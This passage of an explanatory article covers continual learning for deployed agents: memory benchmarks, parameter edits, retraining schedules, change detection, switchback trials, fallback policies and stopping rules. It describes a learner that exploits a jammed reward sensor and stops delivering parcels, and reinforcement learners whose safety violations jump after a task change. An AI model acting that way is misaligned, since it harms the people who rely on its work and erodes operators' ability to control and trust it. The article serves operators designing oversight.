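*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) reduces this problem by testing each proposed lesson on actual code and storing it under the type of task it came from. In 27 random sequences of code-repair tasks, the agent scored on average 0.063 higher than with one shared memory and 0.055 higher than with a memory that never changed. The shared memory scored slightly lower on average than the unchanging one.

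Lessons also go out of date. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that when a tool's interface changes, stored records of how to use it become invalid, and that few systems track versions. In the parcel example, the note about kilograms should carry the tool's version number. When that number changes, the agent should reread the tool's description before trusting the note.

### Does experience help, and does it survive a change?

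A model can perform well because it was strong to begin with. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses six tasks in which the agent can improve only by learning from experience. Each task is a sequence of problems that share a hidden pattern, such as a poker opponent's playing style. The pattern is specific to the task, so a model can't know it from training, but earlier problems provide evidence about it.

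In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about a product-review database with obscure table and column names. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer after q queries scores 1 − q/15, and a wrong answer scores 0. The agent needs fewer queries if it remembers where the data is.

After the twentieth question, the database changes. One table gets a new name and loses some rows, and one type of date is split into year and month. A new column holds the updated prices of electronics, but the old price column remains, so an agent that repeats its old price query gets an outdated answer and no error message, just as the courier tool accepted 22 kilograms.

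Each agent does the task twice, once keeping its memory and once starting afresh with every question. The gain is the difference in reward. To compare tasks, Asawa and colleagues divide it by the most the agent could have gained:

normalised gain = (reward with memory − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the coding agent Claude Code scored 8.20 out of 40 on the database task without memory and 22.05 with it. It gained 13.85 of the 31.80 points still available, a normalised gain of 43.6 per cent.

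These are some of the results, with the gain averaged over the six tasks and the cost added up:

| Model and type of memory | Normalised gain | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history in the prompt | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 (automatic notes and retrieval) | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4, full history in the prompt | 20.1% | $18.40 |
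| Claude Opus 4.7, full history in the prompt | 19.5% | $49.60 |
| GPT-5.4, ACE (a playbook updated after each problem) | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4, a notepad the model edits | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. It did outperform the notepad and ACE, but Mem0 did equally well with the same model. In a talk, *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) cautions that the sequences may have been too short to show the limits of keeping everything in the prompt.

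Memory sometimes hurt performance. Over 120 hands of poker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (a standard forced bet) without memory but only 115 with its notepad.

Asawa and colleagues report that models often held on to early, incorrect beliefs even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Their published transcripts also show related failures. In one, an agent had to estimate survival rates for 36 groups of patients from a series of medical studies. By the fifteenth study, it had already seen evidence on groups that this study did not cover. But it decided that the definitions of 28 groups belonged to some other study, so it ignored the earlier evidence and gave all 28 the same estimate.

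In another transcript, an agent that forecast furniture sales overreacted to feedback. After a score of 0.945, it decided that it had predicted too many sales of one bed frame in New York, and forecast about 230 a year with no growth. After a score of 0.936, it decided that it had predicted too few, and forecast a rise from 321 to 580 over four years. The score didn't indicate whether any forecast had been too high or too low.

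The gain measure separates learning from initial skill but doesn't isolate how well an agent revises its beliefs. On the database task, an agent could make most of its gain before the change. Asawa and colleagues also report gain separately for the first problem after each change and for all later problems, but the second figure mixes relearning with ordinary learning. An owner could add a third run that erases the agent's memory only when the change happens. If the agent then does better than with its full memory, its old beliefs are hurting its performance more than they help.

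The order of tasks also matters. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built sequences of coding, research and language tasks in which later tasks reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. They measured how much earlier experience improved later results in these sequences and in ordinary ones, where earlier work may not be useful again.

The ordinary sequences hardly distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, while the controlled sequences showed more clearly which designs helped agents learn. In ordinary sequences and on held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse. A low gain may therefore mean that the memory is bad or that there was nothing to learn from the tasks. A company can start to find out which by checking how often its tasks repeat. The researchers' own design, MemProbe, stores past interactions,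 insights and skills and filters out unreliable experiences.

*SCLATE* (2026) found more favourable results when it simulated 30 workdays with ten models. Every type of memory beat having none, but adding a separate memory system to the agent's own lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases. Similarly, in Continual Learning Bench, all the systems gained from memory on average, but more elaborate memory was not reliably better.

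### Changing the parameters

Neither Continual Learning Bench nor AgentCL tested updates to the parameters. Such updates attack the stored response directly, so the agent no longer needs a note or document to override it. One method is model editing, which makes a small, targeted change to correct a particular piece of knowledge. For an outdated library call, it involves four steps:

1. Collect prompts that lead the model to the old call, and pair them with the correct new one.
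2. Adjust a limited set of parameters until the new call becomes more likely.
3. Test the model on differently worded prompts, to see whether it learned more than the examples.
4. Test it on unrelated tasks, to check for catastrophic forgetting.

Larger updates use fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, as in Cursor's frequent releases. In either case, a model may learn to repeat a new fact without learning to use it. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* therefore introduces tests of whether a model can revise outdated beliefs, combine new facts with old ones, and use the new facts when a question only hints at them.

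A parameter update also affects every user of the model. Suppose the courier company's largest customer still runs the old version of ship_parcel, which takes the weight in pounds. A model edited to prefer weight_kg would make the opposite error there by calling the old version with the new parameter, and that customer's prompt would have to override the edited preference.

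## Deciding when to freeze, retrain or keep updating an agent

Updates can do harm as well as good, so an operator has to decide whether to freeze the policy, retrain it periodically and release new versions, or let it keep updating while in use.

| Regime | Main advantage | Main danger | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | The agent in use is the one that passed the tests | It falls behind when the environment changes | Stable environments, or ones with an accurate simulator |
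| Periodic retraining | People can check each version before release | Performance declines between versions, and a new version may be worse | Slow changes, or results that arrive late |
| Continual updating | The agent adapts without waiting for a release | A faulty reward can change the policy before anyone notices | Frequent changes, quick and reliable rewards, cheap mistakes |

### Testing, control and speed

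A fixed policy is the easiest to test thoroughly. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent fails less than once in a thousand runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. A fixed policy needs these runs only once, but an agent with a new version every two hours, like Cursor's Tab, would need about 36,000 runs a day for the same confidence in each version.

A fixed policy can also be good enough when the environment is stable and easy to simulate. Gazi and colleagues cite an agent that beat champion drivers in the racing game Gran Turismo.

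Periodic retraining lets people examine the results and redesign the agent before releasing it again. A health app may need such a redesign when a new sensor changes what it can observe, because an agent that only adjusts its parameters can't add the sensor to its own input. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) also favours periodic retraining for insurance pricing, because it makes models more stable and easier to interpret.

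Retraining doesn't guarantee human control, though. *Event-Driven ML Pipeline Orchestration for Manufacturing* (2026) describes a largely automated retraining system for factories. The system first learns a model of the manufacturing process from sensor data and tests it on past records. If the model passes, the system uses it to train a control policy by reinforcement learning, tests that too, and sends it to the factory's controller. This takes roughly two to four hours. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) lists three triggers for retraining: a large enough drop in performance, a change of equipment, or enough new data.

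Continual updating makes the most sense when useful information goes out of date faster than people can prepare releases. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, compared update methods on five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40 per cent compared with alternatives that included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. This is good evidence that protecting old knowledge during updates can save money, but the study concerns prediction, not control. An agent that controls machines also changes the data it will learn from, so a bad update can produce bad data, which can then cause another bad update.

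### How often to retrain

Suppose that an agent's daily losses grow by c dollars each day after an update, and that each update costs K dollars. With T days between updates, the average cost per day is

K/T + cT/2

Suppose each update costs K, and the daily loss from an outdated policy grows by c each day until the next update. The average daily cost of updates and losses combined is lowest when the operator retrains every T = √(2K/c) days. If c is $10 and an update costs $2,000, the best interval is 20 days. If automation cuts the cost of an update to $50, the best interval falls to about three days.

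But K should include the harm that a bad update might do. If one update in twenty causes $10,000 of damage before someone reverses it, that adds an average of $500 to the cost of each update. The best interval for the expensive update rises only from 20 days to 22, while the interval for the cheap one rises from three days to ten or eleven.

Parts of the same system can also go out of date at different rates. *Drafting for the Players* (2026) studied a system that helps teams choose characters in an online battle game. The researchers replayed 2.8 years of games, during which a new version came out about once a month. Without updates, a model of the characters lost an average of 1 percentage point of accuracy, about 15 per cent of its edge. Retraining it after every third version, with fresh statistics in between, reduced the loss to 0.02 points. Records of individual players went out of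 date much faster. A week's delay in updating them removed a fifth of the accuracy they added, and a month's delay removed 40 per cent.

A new version can also be worse than the old one. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated two self-driving planners on seven groups of recorded traffic scenes, one group after another, and compared each updated planner with the one they had started from, which stood for the version in service. In simulations where the planner controlled the car, none of the 24 main runs produced a measurable improvement. In the worst case, a planner's driving score fell from 0.82 to 0.32. It failed 28 scenarios that it had previously passed and passed only two that it had previously failed. Replaying some old scenes during the same kind of update kept the score at 0.83.

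A less demanding test would have misled the operator. When Li and colleagues compared planned routes with those of the recorded human drivers, one planner seemed to improve in six of 12 runs, but it drove worse in all 12. Right after the planner trained on each group, its average score on that group was already lower than before the updates. A standard measure of forgetting missed this loss because it tracks only changes after that point. These planners learned by imitating drivers, so agents trained by reward may respond differently to updates, but comparing the updated version with the one in service is useful for any agent.

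### Is a fixed policy safer?

Behdin and colleagues argue that because the environment will change, a fixed policy either becomes unsafe or needs people to intervene, which carries its own risks. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a fixed policy fails as friction builds up, while a continual learner maintains its performance. Like their general case for continual learning, this argument applies only where a trustworthy reward signal is still available.

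This is a strong argument against leaving a fixed policy unmonitored, but a weaker one against a fixed policy that someone monitors and retrains, because that policy also adapts, though later and after a check. The condition about reward also excludes many deployments. Suppose a warehouse robot receives a reward whenever a scale on the packing table registers a parcel.

If the scale stops sending data, the robot has no real rewards to learn from. Its policy stays fixed if the software skips the missing rewards, but if the software records them as zeros, the robot learns that deliveries bring no reward.

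The signal may also arrive late. If customers report broken goods after three weeks and the robot moves 500 parcels a day, it will handle 10,500 parcels before the first report of a new kind of damage. Behdin and colleagues suggest that an agent can sometimes bridge a delay by learning from changes in its value estimates. But those estimates may also be out of date, in which case retraining less often may be wiser. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) reports that, with delayed feedback, a cautious method that learned when to retrain beat a fixed schedule with the same number of updates.

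The worst case is an incorrect reward signal. If the scale jams and always registers a parcel, a continual learner gets full reward whatever it does and may gradually stop delivering parcels, while a fixed policy would keep delivering them. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that a failing sensor can corrupt the learning signal, which is why they require a trustworthy one. An operator therefore needs a second source of evidence, such as a daily hand count of parcels, before letting the reward change the policy.

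### Learning new conditions without forgetting old limits

Even with a correct reward, an agent may break safety rules while it adapts. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested this in three simulations:

- A two-legged "cheetah" has to run without exceeding a speed limit. Every million steps, it loses a leg or gets one back.
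- A four-legged "ant" has a similar task and loses two legs at a time.
- A robot arm has to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then do all three again, without tipping over a coffee mug in its way.

Some methods penalise safety violations and others protect old knowledge. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a common method of the second kind, estimates how important each parameter was for earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. Coursey and colleagues combined both aims in Safe EWC, which uses EWC and also subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward.

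In the table, forgetting is the performance lost when a task returns, as a share of the improvement made during training. Safety cost reflects the cheetah speeding and the arm tipping the mug.

| Method | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: safety cost | Arm: success | Arm: forgetting | Arm: safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (reward only) | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
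| CPO (safety constraint) | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.37 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |

CPO kept the cheetah's safety cost low but forgot far more than plain PPO. EWC alone did little to improve safety. Safe EWC kept both safety cost and forgetting low in the cheetah task. It rarely completed the arm's tasks, though, and doing so little makes the arm less likely to knock over a mug. The ant forgot little under most methods, partly because it was still improving when the sequence ended.

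Safety and memory don't always conflict. Another safety method, CPPO-PID, had a low safety cost in the cheetah task and forgot no more than PPO. In the arm task, though, it succeeded only 1 per cent of the time. Safety costs in the arm task also varied greatly between the five training runs, so the differences between methods on that task are uncertain.

The most worrying result for an operator is that CPO's safety violations jumped when the arm's task changed from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. They jumped again when the arm later returned to the button. An agent's safety record before a change is therefore a poor guide to how safely it will act in the first hours afterward. Real deployments may be harder, because Coursey and colleagues told the agents when each task began and allowed occasional violations. Where a single violation is unacceptable,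 the agent should be trained in a simulator or on a copy that doesn't control anything.

### Detecting a change

An operator who doesn't know when the environment will change has to infer it from the agent's results. Suppose a robot normally succeeds in 90 per cent of its episodes, and the operator wants to know if this falls to 80 per cent. A few failures in a row may be bad luck. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence:

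1. Start with a score of 0.
2. After each failure, add ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.693, because failures are twice as likely at the lower success rate.
3. After each success, subtract ln(0.9/0.8) = 0.118.
4. If the score falls below 0, set it back to 0, so that a long run of past successes can't hide a new problem.
5. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h.

While the robot is working normally, the test produces a false alarm on average no more than once every eʰ episodes. To guarantee at least 1,000 episodes between false alarms, the operator can set h to ln 1,000, or 6.91. After the success rate falls to 80 per cent, the score rises on average by

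0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118 ≈ 0.0444

per episode. Detection therefore takes roughly 6.91 / 0.0444, or 155 episodes.

The guarantee is very conservative. With this threshold, false alarms would actually be more than 30,000 episodes apart. With a threshold of about 3.5, they would be about 1,000 episodes apart, and the test would detect the change in around 60 episodes. An operator who can simulate the test should set the threshold by simulation.

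During a delay of 155 episodes, the robot fails about 31 times instead of 15 or 16. If a failure means a dropped parcel worth $20, the extra failures cost about $310. Suppose instead that each failure is a collision that costs $50,000, and the rate doubles from one in 1,000 episodes to one in 500. A test designed for those rates, with the same threshold, needs almost 18,000 episodes. In that time the robot has about 18 extra collisions, which cost nearly $900,000.

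Detection takes longer when failures are rarer, but the number of extra failures is similar in both cases because the failures themselves provide most of the evidence. If each failure is serious, the operator should monitor something that goes wrong more often and does less harm, such as hard braking or near misses. Scoring skill separately from reaching the right outcome would also help the operator tell what kind of failure has begun.

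Retraining isn't always worthwhile after an alarm. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026) distinguishes whether results are surprising from whether acting on them is worth the cost. In the parcel example, the lower success rate costs an extra $2 per episode. If retraining costs $2,000 and fully restores performance, it pays for itself after 1,000 episodes. Retraining would waste money if the cause were a wet floor that will be dry tomorrow.

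After an update, the operator also has to recalibrate the test, since the agent's normal success rate may have changed. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) tested a detector based on the model's own training signals and found that the way the model was updated affected how well the detector caught later changes. When the update adjusted a small set of added parameters throughout the network, the detector missed no changes in 30 repetitions and gave false alarms in three. When the update adjusted the network's final layers, the detector took much longer to catch changes.

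### Safeguards before and after release

Before release, the operator can test the agent by changing its environment on purpose. Behdin and colleagues recommend altering rewards, distorting observations and simulating gradual drift. For the warehouse robot, the tests could include a blocked aisle, worn wheels and a jammed scale. The operator should record how many failures occur before the robot recovers, and separately count safety violations in the first episodes after each change. At the end of each test, the operator should restore the original conditions to see what the robot has forgotten.

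The next step is a switchback trial like Lyft's, in which the whole system runs on either the old or the new policy for one period at a time. The operator should choose the policy for each period at random and exclude the start of each period from the analysis, because the previous policy still affects the results then.

Such trials can take a long time. If success rates vary by 4 percentage points from one half-day to the next, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point difference requires about 63 half-days with each policy, or nine weeks in total. A switchback trial will also miss harm that builds up over months, such as a recommender slowly changing its users' tastes. And if the new policy keeps learning during the trial, the result applies only to the versions that ran in those weeks.

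Once the agent is in use, the operator needs a fallback policy that can take over. The last approved version is one candidate, but it may be just as outdated, so the operator should test it under the changed conditions too. Old versions can become useful again if earlier conditions return. In an experiment in *Continual Growth of Autonomous Robots through Independent and Parallel Large-Small Model Collaboration* (2026), a system began using a learned classifier at episode 119 and suspended it at episode 167, after its performance had dropped. The system later reactivated the classifier with its original parameters, without training a new one.

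The operator can also limit what the agent may do while it is uncertain. The robot might slow down, carry only light parcels or ask a person for help. These limits have to work when many agents become uncertain at once, as Waymo's driverless taxis did in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put traffic lights out across much of the city. According to Waymo, its cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm it was safe to go. The power cut caused so many requests that answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service that evening. It later said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

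The cars' driving skills seem to have mattered less here than a safeguard designed for rare, unrelated problems. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, and each request takes a minute. Two people can handle the average load. If every car asks once every ten minutes, the company needs 100 people. An operator should therefore also test the help desk under a citywide failure, and give the agent something safe to do if nobody answers, such as waiting somewhere outside the junction.

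Finally, the operator should write a stopping rule before release, when nobody is yet under pressure to keep the agent running. It should distinguish between stopping the agent's learning and stopping its actions. For the warehouse robot, the rule might be:

- If the scale and the daily hand count disagree by more than 2 per cent, freeze the robot's parameters and restore the version from before the disagreement began.
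- If the cumulative score reaches its threshold, freeze the parameters and switch to the fallback policy while someone looks for the cause.
- If the robot hits a person, or the fallback policy also fails, stop the robot.

The rule should also name who can restart the robot and what evidence they need. For a new version, the evidence could be that it outperforms the fallback policy under the conditions that caused the alarm, with no more safety violations and no loss of performance on the old routes the robot still has to serve.
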